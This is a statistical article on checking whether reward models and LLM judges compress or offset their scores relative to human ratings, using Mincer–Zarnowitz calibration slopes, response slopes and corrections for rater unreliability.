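# Detecting compressed scores in reward models and AI graders by regression against human ratings

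## Graders as predictors of human ratings

Companies that build language models have to assess far more outputs than people could read, so they give most of that work to other models. A grader is any automated system that scores outputs. Its scores stand in for human ratings, where a human rating is the score a person gives the same output, or the average of several people's scores. Anyone who relies on a grader assumes that it ranks answers in the same order people would. Often they also assume that an 8 from the grader means the same as an 8 from people, and that a three-point gap between two grader scores corresponds to a three-point gap between the human ratings.

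A grader can rank work correctly but misjudge how large the differences in quality are. Compression is a common form of this error. The grader's scores cover a narrower range than human ratings do, so poor work scores too high and excellent work too low. Economists found the same problem in forecasts of national income and investment, and by the 1960s they had a test for it, which was to fit a straight line relating actual outcomes to predictions and check its slope. The test also works for graders, with some care about which variable goes on which axis.

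### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to put out a single number for each answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the task as turning human judgments into a scoring function. The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, under a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

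probability that people prefer *a* to *b* = σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*))

R is the reward model's score, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88 percent. The score therefore has a definite meaning relative to other scores. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that a higher score for one of two answers implies that the raters who supplied the training data are more likely to prefer that answer.

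An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no such training. It receives an output and written instructions, often a rubric (a list of marking criteria), and returns a mark. OpenAI offers developers a grader of this type. The developer writes the prompt and sets a numeric range and a pass threshold, and the model returns a number within the range. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used both an LLM judge and a reward model to predict which of two websites people would prefer. The off-the-shelf judge offered the abilities of the strongest models without the data and computing needed to train a reward model. A reward model trained on enough examples from the domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

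Some benchmarks use scores from AI graders. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries against 41,180 rubric criteria, with one request per criterion. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, used human experts, who needed more than an hour on average for each comparison. Its developers also trained an experimental grader, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. These figures measure only agreement on order, because the experts and the grader chose between pieces of work instead of marking them on a scale.

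Graders are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, gets a reward for each, and shifts toward the kinds of answers that receive higher rewards. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not an essay. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that for open-ended tasks, an LLM judge can assess each criterion of a rubric, and the training system combines the verdicts into one reward. Both the size and the sign of that reward affect what the model learns.

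In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared LLM judges with workers who had rated AI outputs for their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that the output was usable without edits. With a pass mark like this, a grader that scores two points too low will fail a lot of work that people would accept.

In all these uses the score is a prediction of a human rating, though the instructions to an LLM judge rarely mention forecasting. The graders studied by Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, were instructed to mark as an instructor would against a rubric. Anyone who reports those marks in place of an instructor's is using them to predict what the instructor would have given. Usually no human rates the outputs, so testing the predictions requires collecting human ratings for a sample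 of them. These ratings don't have to be the truth about quality. Lyu and Thompson treat their workers as the raters whose scores the judge should match, and leave open who is right when the two disagree.

### The prediction-realization diagram

In his 1958 book *Economic Forecasts and Policy*, the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil introduced a simple plot for checking forecasts. Each forecast is a point, with the predicted value on one axis and the actual value on the other. If every forecast were perfect, all the points would lie on the 45-degree line through the origin.

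Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, applied it to 134 forecasts of economic changes by the Dutch government's planning bureau. Sixty-five percent of the forecasts had the right sign but were too small, and 24 percent were too large. The line Theil fitted had a slope of 0.7, so on average the bureau predicted 70 percent of the change that followed.

Theil's chart had realizations on the horizontal axis. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, credited Theil with the diagram but put predictions on the horizontal axis and realizations on the vertical. They knew that the same points yield two different regression lines, depending on which variable is regressed on the other. They chose to regress realizations on predictions because the forecast comes first, so it is useful to know what realization to expect given the forecast.

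For a grader, each output is a point, with the grader's score as its horizontal position and the human rating as its vertical one. The fitted line is

human rating = α + β × grader score + error

The slope β, called the calibration slope, is the average increase in human ratings for each extra point from the grader. It is one when the grader is calibrated, above one when its scores are too compressed, and below one when they are too spread out. The intercept α is the height of the fitted line at a grader score of zero, which no output can get on a scale from 1 to 10. When α is zero and β is one, the fitted line is the line of perfect prediction.

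Mincer and Zarnowitz described two forecasters who make systematic errors. One consistently forecasts too low and could improve by adding a constant to every forecast. The other underestimates high values and overestimates low ones, and could improve by raising the high forecasts and lowering the low ones. A grader with compressed scores makes the same error as the second forecaster. On the diagram, its points lie below the 45-degree line at the left and above it at the right, so the fitted line is steeper than that line.

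### Offset, compression and noise

Suppose people rate five outputs from 1 to 10, and three graders score the same five. The numbers are invented so that each grader has a single fault.

| Output | Human rating | Grader with offset | Grader with compression | Grader with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
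| Mean | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation with human ratings | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Calibration slope β | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intercept α | | 1 | −6 | 0 |

Offset is the mean grader score minus the mean human rating, here 5 − 6 = −1. (Mincer and Zarnowitz subtract in the reverse order, so their bias has the opposite sign.) The grader with offset scores one point too low at every human rating, and adding one point to its scores corrects this.

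Compression means that grader scores change less than human ratings do when quality changes. Between output A and output E, the human rating rises eight points and the compressed score rises four. The compressed score has an offset of zero, because it is too high for the worst outputs and too low for the best, and these errors cancel. Its intercept is still −6, because the intercept equals the offset with the sign reversed only when the slope is one.

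Noise is the error that remains after fitting a straight line. The noisy grader is two points too high on output B, two too low on C and exactly right on E. Both it and the compressed grader miss by 1.2 points on average. Doubling the compressed scores and subtracting six recovers every human rating exactly, but no straight-line correction reduces the noisy grader's squared error. On the diagram, Mincer and Zarnowitz's correction amounts to sliding the points sideways until their mean sits on the 45-degree line, which removes the offset, and then rotating the fitted line until it lies on the diagonal, which corrects the slope and leaves only the noise.

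The scores in the noisy column spread slightly less than the human ratings, yet their calibration slope is exactly one. A grader with imperfect information about an output does best to stay somewhat closer to the average, so only compression beyond what its information warrants (excess compression) counts as a fault. Regressing grader scores on human ratings instead gives a slope of 0.75 for the same five points, so a slope is hard to interpret unless the direction of the regression is stated.

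Real graders mix all three faults. Compression has an older name, central tendency, from the study of human raters. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges drew their scores toward the middle of the scale. The opposite fault also occurs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an LLM judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of raw and cleaned-up code samples. The judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the human's. One rater and 20 pairs is thin evidence, and the paper doesn't establish whether the judge or the human had the gap wrong.

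### Why correlation misses offset and compression

Most evaluations of graders report the correlation with human ratings, or the share of pairs that the grader puts in the right order. In the table, the correlation is 1.00 for both the grader with offset and the grader with compression. Multiplying all of a grader's scores by 0.5 and adding 2 leaves any grader's correlation unchanged. The added 2 has no effect because a correlation depends only on each score's distance from the mean. The 0.5 cancels because it halves both the covariance between scores and human ratings, which is in the numerator, and the standard deviation of the scores, which is in the denominator.

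Halving the noisy grader's scores and adding 2 turns 3, 6, 4, 7, 10 into 3.5, 5, 4, 5.5, 7. The correlation is still 0.87, but the mean drops from 6 to 5 and the calibration slope doubles from 1 to 2, so the grader now has an offset and excess compression. Rank agreement is even less sensitive, since it stays the same under any change that keeps the order, including one that compresses the top half of the scale and leaves the bottom half alone.

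*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) points out that two measurements correlate perfectly if their points lie along any straight line, but agree only if the points lie on the line of equality. Its example is skinfold calipers, which measure a double thickness of fat. The caliper reading and half that reading have a correlation of 1.0, though one is always twice the other. Bland and Altman also rejected regression for comparing two instruments when neither was known to be correct, and preferred to plot the difference between the instruments against their average. With a grader, the human rating is by definition the target and the score is there to predict it, so a regression of human ratings on scores is suitable.

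A judge can rank responses in the same order as a human rater and still accept far more or far fewer of them. Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rankings are identical, but with a pass mark of 7 the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. In Lyu and Thompson's data, workers accepted 61.1 percent of responses. The 33 judge configurations accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 percent of the same responses, though all of them ordered responses better than chance.

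Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. The judges' correlations with the human marks were similar, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56, and did not reveal how much the judges differed in severity. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe averaged 189 below.

A grader chosen for its high correlation can even have one of the largest offsets. Alexander had seven models mark student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, on rubric items worth 100 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but marked 41 points lower than they did on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, and the smallest offset, about −6 points. The assistants may have been generous, but Opus's marks still could not replace theirs without an adjustment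 for the offset, which correlation does not measure.

Correlation is a suitable statistic when a grader is used to pick the best of ten answers. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a grader whose scores are uniformly low or compressed still picks the same answer. Correlation is the wrong statistic for a pass rate, or for any claim about how much better one system is than another.

### When the scales differ

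The regression applies directly when the grader and the people score the same outputs on the same scale. For Sunkavalli's essays, judges and humans both mark out of 1,000 on the exam's five competencies. In Lyu and Thompson's work, both use a nine-point scale with the same labels for 1, 7 and 9. The rubrics must match as well as the range of numbers. Alexander's models and teaching assistants used slightly different rubrics, and the comparison covers only the 22 items common to both. If it had included the other items, part of the offset would have come from the rubrics.

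The scores from a reward model trained on comparisons, such as 3.2 or −1.4, are not marks on a rating scale. Adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between scores, so the offset from human ratings has no meaning. The unit is also a convention, since Lyu and Thompson note that scores recovered from paired comparisons are fixed only up to location and scale. Someone could still regress human ratings on the scores, but a slope of one would be a coincidence, and a slope of four would not indicate compression. The test for these models instead compares the probability implied by a gap in scores with how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the formula gives 88 percent for one answer over another, people should prefer that answer in about 88 of 100 such pairs.

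## Two regressions and what a slope below one means in each

When a grader and people mark the same outputs on the same scale, either set of scores can be regressed on the other. Regressing human ratings on grader scores gives the calibration slope, b, which is the β in Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression. Regressing grader scores on human ratings gives the response slope, d, which is the average rise in the grader's score for each extra point in the human rating. A b of 0.6 means the grader's scores are too spread out, but with a d of 0.6 they could be too spread out, too compressed or exactly right.

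### How the two slopes are related

A least-squares slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. The covariance is the correlation r times both standard deviations (SD), so one of them cancels in each slope:

b = r × SD(human) / SD(score)

d = r × SD(score) / SD(human)

Multiplying the slopes together cancels both standard deviations:

b × d = r²

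The two slopes are reciprocals of each other only when the correlation is perfect, as it was for the compressed grader with five outputs, which had a b of 2 and a d of 0.5. The noisy grader had a b of 1 and a d of 0.75. On a diagram with scores on the horizontal axis, regressing human ratings on scores minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, while regressing scores on human ratings minimizes the squared horizontal distances. Both lines pass through the point where the two means meet, and the angle between them grows as the points become more scattered.

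Mincer and Zarnowitz put the forecast on the right-hand side because it comes first, and that choice also has a statistical advantage. In this direction the slope equals one only when the forecast error is uncorrelated with the forecast, and then no stretching or shrinking of the forecasts can reduce their squared error. Mincer and Zarnowitz called such forecasts efficient, and they split the mean squared error of any forecast into three parts:

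mean squared error = offset² + (1 − b)² × Var(score) + (1 − r²) × Var(human)

Their straight-line correction removes the first two parts and leaves the third, which is the noise.

### The best predictor has a response slope below one

Suppose a grader uses everything it can detect in an output, X, to give the score P with the smallest mean squared error against the human rating H. Then P is the average human rating of all outputs that look the same to the grader, or P = E[H | X].

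Both slopes follow from this. The error e = H − P averages zero among outputs with the same X, because P is their average. P depends only on X, so the error is uncorrelated with it. Writing H as P + e gives

Cov(H, P) = Cov(P + e, P) = Var(P)

Dividing this covariance by the variance of the scores gives the calibration slope, and dividing it by the variance of the human ratings gives the response slope:

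b = Var(P) / Var(P) = 1

d = Var(P) / Var(H) = R²

R² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the scores account for. Since Var(H) = Var(P) + Var(e), R² is below one whenever any error remains. If a grader's scores are the best predictions its information permits, and they account for 36 percent of the variance in human ratings, its response slope is 0.36.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same result for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model. The average prediction for a given outcome lies only R² times as far from the mean as the outcome itself, so predictions tend to be too low for high outcomes and too high for low ones. Lee and Chen call this slope of predictions on outcomes the "calibration slope", a name more often given to the slope of outcomes on predictions.

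In Lee and Chen's simulations, the response slope of least-squares predictions ranged from 0.34 to 0.84, depending mostly on how much random noise they added to the outcome. With two predictors and 500 observations, doubling the noise cut the slope from 0.67 to 0.34. They then fitted a constrained regression that forces this slope to equal one. This raised the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.37 at the lower noise level and from 0.99 to 3.01 at the higher level. The outcome's variance at the higher level was 1.5, so always predicting the average would have given about half the squared error of the constrained predictions.

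Mincer and Zarnowitz had similarly concluded that unbiased and efficient economic forecasts understate changes, because the variance of actual changes equals the variance of predicted changes plus that of the error. They traced the shortfall to incomplete information. The same shortfall appears between human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a slope of 0.50 when regressing one rater's marks on another's, simply because the two disagreed. Random error in the human ratings lowers d further, since no grader can predict it, but does not change b on average.

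A grader can have a calibration slope of one and still be inaccurate. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor that returns the overall mean for every input. It is calibrated, since outcomes average exactly what it predicts, but it can't tell inputs apart. A grader that gives nearly every essay a 6 could be calibrated in the same way. For a calibrated grader, d equals r² and so measures accuracy.

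A calibrated grader therefore has b = 1 and d = r². A value of b above one means the scores are too compressed, and a value below one means they are too spread out. It follows from the slope formula that the standard deviation of a calibrated grader's scores is r times that of the human ratings.

Mincer and Zarnowitz's figures include an example of each fault. Between 1953 and 1963, the annual changes in the American index of industrial production had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. One group of forecasters predicted changes with a standard deviation of only 5.0, and its calibration slope was 1.30. Another group's predictions had a standard deviation of 9.5 and a calibration slope of 0.83. Dividing the reported r² values, 0.57 and 0.85, by these slopes gives response slopes of 0.44 and 1.01. Judged by the response slope alone, the second group's forecasts look almost perfectly scaled,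 but they varied too much and would have been more accurate if shrunk toward their average. The record covers only eleven years, and neither calibration slope differs from one at the 10 percent significance level, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of the forecasters' habits.

### Three graders with the same correlation

Suppose people rate a large set of outputs from 1 to 5, and their ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Three graders score the same outputs, and each grader's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings.

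| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SD of scores | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Calibration slope b (human on score) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Intercept, human on score | −1.08 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Response slope d (score on human) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Intercept, score on human | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| Mean squared error | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

All three response slopes are below one, but only grader A has excess compression. Grader B's scores are too spread out and grader C's are calibrated. If a study reported only d, grader B would look the best of the three, and A and C would look almost equally compressed. Comparing d with r², which is 0.36 here, sorts them correctly, because d is below r² for A, above it for B and matches it for C.

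Two outputs that grader A scores 2.4 and 4.4 have expected human ratings of 1.8 and 4.2, so a gap of 2 points between scores corresponds to a gap of 2.4 between ratings. The higher score is too high by 0.2, although compression normally makes scores at the top too low, because grader A also has an offset of +0.4. The fitted line meets the line of perfect prediction only at a score of 5.4, beyond the end of the scale. A calibration slope above one therefore shows that gaps between scores are too small, but the direction of the error at a particular score also depends on the offset.

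Grader B's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings. The two histograms could be identical, so a developer who compared only those would find nothing wrong. But outputs that grader B scores 5 have an average human rating of 4.2, and outputs it scores 1 average 1.8. Because the correlation is only 0.6, scores spread as widely as the human ratings are too extreme as predictions of those ratings.

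Grader C's scores need no correction, since outputs it scores 4 average 4 from people. They still look compressed when regressed on the human ratings, because outputs that people rate 5 get 3.72 on average and outputs that people rate 1 get 2.28. Stretching the scores until these averages were 5 and 1 would raise the grader's mean squared error from 0.64 to 1.78, which is worse than the error of 1 from giving every output a 3.

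The table also shows that compression can add little to squared error. Grader A's squared error exceeds grader C's by 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from its offset and 0.01 from its compression. A developer who tracked only squared error would have little reason to correct the slope, even though the slope determines how far apart two outputs appear to be.

Nearly any grader whose scores correlate moderately with human ratings would fail a test that required d to equal one. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, the grader's response slope is below one unless the standard deviation of its scores is at least 1.67 times that of the human ratings.

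### Why trained predictors shrink toward the mean

The simplest cause is limited information. Suppose a grader can't run the code it marks, and people give half of a set of similar-looking programs a 5 and the other half a 3. A score of 4 for all of them minimizes the squared error. The grader's scores then vary less than the human ratings, and training that penalizes squared error pushes a model toward this behavior. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, a 2024 paper on estimating people's ages from brain scans, reports that many models reduce mean squared error by allowing systematic errors at high and low values. Methods that removed those errors generally had a higher mean squared error than the ordinary models.

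Noise in the inputs produces the same pattern. Astronomers who use machine learning to estimate properties of stars often find that high values come out too low and low values too high. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, worked out the effect for a model with one input, measured with error. The slope of predicted values on true values is

λ = 1 / (1 + (σₓ / σ_range)²)

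where σₓ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and σ_range is the standard deviation of the true input. With measurement error a tenth as large as the true spread, the slope is 0.99. At a third it is 0.90, and when the two are equal it is 0.50.

The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so more training data doesn't change the slope. More accurate labels don't help either, because the noise is in the input. Additional inputs help if they carry the same signal with independent errors. In Ting's simulations of stellar spectra at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, using 10 informative wavelengths to estimate a star's metal content gave a slope of 0.63, and using 100 raised it to 0.85.

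A more flexible model can have the same problem. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network with more than 4,000 adjustable parameters on a simple linear relationship with noisy inputs. Its slopes followed the same formula as linear regression. They were about 0.1 when the noise was roughly three times the signal, 0.5 when the two were equal, and 0.9 when the signal was three times the noise. Changing the strength of regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages overfitting, made no difference.

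Ting calls this a bias, and it is one for an astronomer who wants the right value for an extreme star. But the slope here is a response slope. In the one-input linear case, the variance of the predictions and their covariance with the true values both equal λ times the variance of the true values. The calibration slope is therefore one, which means the predictions have shrunk exactly as much as the noise in the inputs warrants.

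Excess compression can appear when conditions change after training. A model trained on inputs with as much noise as signal will learn to halve every deviation from the mean. It will still do so when given clean inputs, and its calibration slope will then be 2. Similarly, a model that learned to shrink heavily because its training examples were much alike will shrink too much when the true values are more spread out, since noise is then a smaller share of the variation in its inputs.

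Some methods, such as random forests, shrink their predictions too much even under the conditions they were trained in. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) found systematic errors in these predictions even on artificial data where the inputs completely determined the outcome, so limited information can't explain the shrinkage there. A correction learned from the training data also reduced the squared error on test data, which would be impossible if the forests had already made the best use of their inputs. Boosting, which repeatedly fits new trees to the errors of earlier ones, didn't have this problem.

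The shrinkage in an LLM judge's scores could come from any of these sources or from none of them. Nobody trained the judge to minimize squared error against the particular people whose ratings it is supposed to predict. Its scores may bunch together because of the rubric's wording or because it tends to output the same few numbers, and the amount of bunching need not match how well the judge can detect differences in quality. The argument for a calibration slope of one applies to an ideal predictor, so whether a judge comes close has to be measured.

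### The case for calibration given the score

A grader can be calibrated in two senses. People's ratings could average 4 on the outputs it scores 4, or its scores could average 4 on the outputs people rate 4. Because b × d = r², both slopes can equal one only when r is one. Any real grader has an r below one, so someone has to choose which kind of calibration to require.

The argument for calibration given the score is that users have only the score when they make a decision. If a company publishes answers scored above 4, it needs to know how good those answers are. It can't select answers by their human ratings, because it is using the grader to avoid collecting those ratings.

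Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes this argument with supermarket sales. A retailer forecasts daily sales for about 10,000 products and wants to check the forecasts for both fast and slow sellers. Grouping the products by forecast and comparing each group's average forecast with its average sales gives the right answer. Many people would instead group the products by how many sold, but Tichy shows that even forecasts that are perfectly calibrated by construction fail that check. The clearest case is products that sold nothing that day. Forecasts can't be negative, and all of these were above zero, so the group appears over-forecast however good the forecasts were.

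The same thing happens at the top of a rating scale. A grader can't give more than 10 to outputs that people rate 10 out of 10, so if it sometimes gives them less, its average for them must be too low. A researcher who collects such outputs, finds that a grader gives them 8.5 on average and concludes that its scores are compressed is making the same mistake as the retailer.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that evaluating forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes can reward bad forecasts. The paper simulates an outcome of which a third of the variance is predictable. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it honestly, while another knows just as much but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the other's was 6.96. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the honest forecaster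 did worse, with an error of 2.12 against 1.61. The honest forecasts had a response slope of one third, so on average they necessarily fell short when the outcome was extreme. Developers who check a grader's scores only on the outputs people liked best could likewise end up preferring a grader that inflates every score.

Tichy also points out that the right average forecast for a given outcome depends on everything else in the pool. A small dealer that sold ten luxury cars in a day probably predicted fewer, because ten would be a record, while a supermarket that sold ten bottles of orange juice probably predicted more, because ten would be a poor day. Similarly, a grader that uses limited information well should give 7-quality essays a different average score in a weak collection than in a strong one. Its response slope would also change with the spread of quality in the collection, even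 if the average human rating behind each score stayed the same.

### The case for calibration given the quality

People whose work is being graded have reason to object. Grader C gives an output that people would rate 5 a score of 3.72 on average. Even if all the outputs it scores 3.72 also average 3.72 from people, whoever produced the 5 loses more than a point because the grader doesn't reliably distinguish that output from weaker ones. People who produced the worst outputs gain for the same reason.

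Educational testing has long had this conflict. Classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement error in exams, assumes that each person's errors would average zero over many testings. Expected scores then match true ability at every level, so regressing observed scores on true scores gives a slope of one. Regressed score estimates move each person's score toward the mean to predict true ability better, which lowers strong students' scores and raises weak students' scores. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, argues that the linear regression behind these estimates is inconsistent with some of the theory's traditional assumptions.

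Shrinkage can also treat groups unequally. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) studies predictions of applicants' ability. When the data carry information about group membership, predictions for each group shrink toward that group's own mean, so two equally able applicants can receive different predictions because their groups have different averages. Calibration given the score doesn't prevent this, since using group averages may make the predictions more accurate. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) give up some accuracy to address the problem by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the usual squared error.

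Brain age researchers also put calibration given the true value first, but for a different reason. A model estimates a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers treat the difference between estimated and actual age as a possible sign of disease. If the model overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people, that difference partly reflects age itself. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* notes that correcting this bias matters when comparing the average difference between groups of patients and when using one person's difference as a marker of disease.

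*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* followed this practice with participants aged 7 to 20. The slope of predicted on actual age was 0.77, and the study corrected the predictions to bring them closer to the line of perfect prediction. Before correction, R² was 0.76, almost the same as the slope, as the theory implies for a well-fitted model. Dividing the squared correlation by the slope gives a calibration slope of about 0.98, so the original predictions already had nearly the right spread for predictions based only on the scan.

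The correction also reduced the average error from 1.55 to 1.41 years and raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. A single straight-line adjustment can't change the correlation, so the procedure probably used the participants' actual ages. Brain researchers have those ages on file, but applying the same correction to a grader would require a human rating of every new output, which would make the grader unnecessary.

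The response slope matters to AI developers mainly because they use graders to compare systems. Lee and Chen show that using predictions in place of outcomes to estimate a relationship with another variable multiplies the estimate by the response slope, if the predictions are related to that variable only through the true outcome. For grader C, a one-point difference between two systems' average human ratings would therefore appear as a difference of 0.36 in average scores, even though the grader is calibrated over the whole set of outputs.

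This condition holds when the grader's errors are unrelated to which system wrote the output. By contrast, an ideal predictor of human ratings that could identify the system behind each output would reproduce each system's average human rating, so the full one-point difference would remain. Real graders probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A calibration slope of one in the pooled data therefore leaves the size of the gap between the systems uncertain, and a developer who wants to report the size of an improvement needs human ratings from both.

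## Collecting human ratings and allowing for their noise

Two people often rate the same output differently, and the same person may rate it differently on another day. Human ratings therefore contain random error. On average this error doesn't change the calibration slope, but it flattens the response slope, so even a perfect grader looks compressed when someone regresses its scores on human ratings.

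### Building the comparison sample

To test a grader, a developer should draw a random sample of the outputs it will score in practice, such as a chatbot's answers from one month. The raters should come from the group whose judgment the scores are meant to replace, such as customers, teachers or doctors. They need the same instructions, rubric and scale as the grader. Each rater works alone and rates the outputs in random order, without seeing the grader's scores or anyone else's ratings.

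At least some outputs need a rating from a second person, because with only one rating per output, rater error can't be separated from differences in quality. The developer should store every rating separately, with a code for the rater, because a file of averages doesn't show how much the raters disagreed.

An output's true quality here means the average rating it would get from everyone in the chosen group. Each actual rating is then

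human rating = true quality + rater error

If the raters are a random draw from the group, their errors average zero at every level of quality.

### What rater error does to each slope

Reliability is the share of the variance in human ratings that comes from true quality:

reliability = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Take a pool of outputs whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The variance of the ratings is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so the reliability is 1 / 1.64, or 0.61. Now let the grader be perfect, so that its score equals true quality for every output. The rater's errors are unrelated to quality, so the covariance between scores and ratings is simply the variance of true quality, which is 1. The slopes are

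calibration slope = 1 / Var(score) = 1 / 1 = 1

response slope = 1 / Var(rating) = 1 / 1.64 = 0.61

Averaging several raters shrinks the error and brings the response slope closer to one, while the calibration slope stays where it was.

| Raters averaged | SD of error in the average | Response slope | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1 |
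| 9 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1 |

The diagram shows why. When human ratings are on the vertical axis, errors move points up as often as down at each score, so the line through their averages does not shift. When they are on the horizontal axis, errors spread the points sideways, so the same rise in scores covers a wider range of ratings and the line is flatter. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation.

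Fontanari and Santos (2026) show in *The Same Problem by Different Names* that error in the right-hand variable also shifts the intercept. If the outputs in the example have a mean quality of 3, the response line becomes 1.17 + 0.61 × rating. The perfect grader then appears to give 4.22 to outputs rated 5 and 1.78 to outputs rated 1.

A larger sample doesn't help, as with the noisy inputs that Ting studied. With one rating per output, ten thousand outputs would give 0.61 just as a hundred would, only more precisely.

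For an imperfect grader, the response slope is the reliability of the ratings times the noise-corrected response slope, which is the slope that error-free ratings would have given. A calibrated grader that accounts for half the variance in true quality has a noise-corrected response slope of 0.5. Against a single rater with a reliability of 0.61, its response slope is 0.30. The grader's limited information lowers the slope from 1 to 0.5, and rater error lowers it from 0.5 to 0.30. Neither drop comes from a fault in the grader's scale.

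Rater error lowers r² and d by the same factor, so their ratio, the calibration slope, doesn't change. Someone who only wants to know whether a grader has excess compression can therefore use the calibration slope and skip the correction. The correction matters for anyone who reports a response slope or compares response slopes from studies whose raters differed in reliability.

The reliability of a single person's ratings can differ greatly between studies. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), it was between 0.49 and 0.55 on three criteria, so regressing scores on one person's ratings would have cut the response slope roughly in half. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967, so using one annotator's ratings would lower the slope by only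 about 3 percent.

### Correcting the response slope

The most direct remedy is to average more raters. If one rating has reliability R and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With nine raters and R = 0.967, this gives 0.996, the group reliability that *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports.

The extra ratings should come from different people. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, used repeat measurements from the UK Biobank health study to calculate correction factors (one divided by the reliability). The factor for a single reading of diastolic blood pressure was 1.64, the same as for the rater in the example. Averaging two readings with independent errors would have lowered it to about 1.3, but averaging two from the same visit lowered it only to 1.58. Evidently, much of the variation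 was between visits, which were about four years apart, so both readings from one visit shared it. (Some of this variation was probably lasting change in people's blood pressure.) Similarly, asking one person to rate an output twice in an afternoon reduces the effect of momentary lapses but not of the person's habits.

A cheaper method is to collect second ratings for only part of the sample, estimate the reliability from those, and divide:

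noise-corrected response slope = response slope / reliability

Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, describes two ways to estimate the reliability. One is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between outputs with the variation among ratings of the same output. The other is the slope from regressing the second rating on the first. If different people rate different outputs, the developer needs a version of the intraclass correlation that counts differences in strictness between raters as error.

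Morgan and colleagues also give a formula for how many items need a second measurement. For an expected correction factor c, and a 95 percent confidence interval that extends a fraction δ on either side of it, the number is

n = (1.96 / δ)² × (c − 1/c)²

For the rater in the example, c is 1.64, so estimating the factor to within 20 percent would take about 102 outputs with two ratings each, and getting within 10 percent would take 408. Too few repeats can make the correction useless. Berglund describes a medical study with an uncorrected slope of −0.43 and a confidence interval from −0.47 to −0.39. With repeat measurements for only 2 percent of participants, the corrected slope was −0.57, but the interval widened to between −0.78 and −0.36.

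The third remedy uses a second rater as what econometricians call an instrument, a variable that shares the signal in a noisy measurement but not its error. The formula is

noise-corrected response slope = Cov(score, rater 2) / Cov(rater 1, rater 2)

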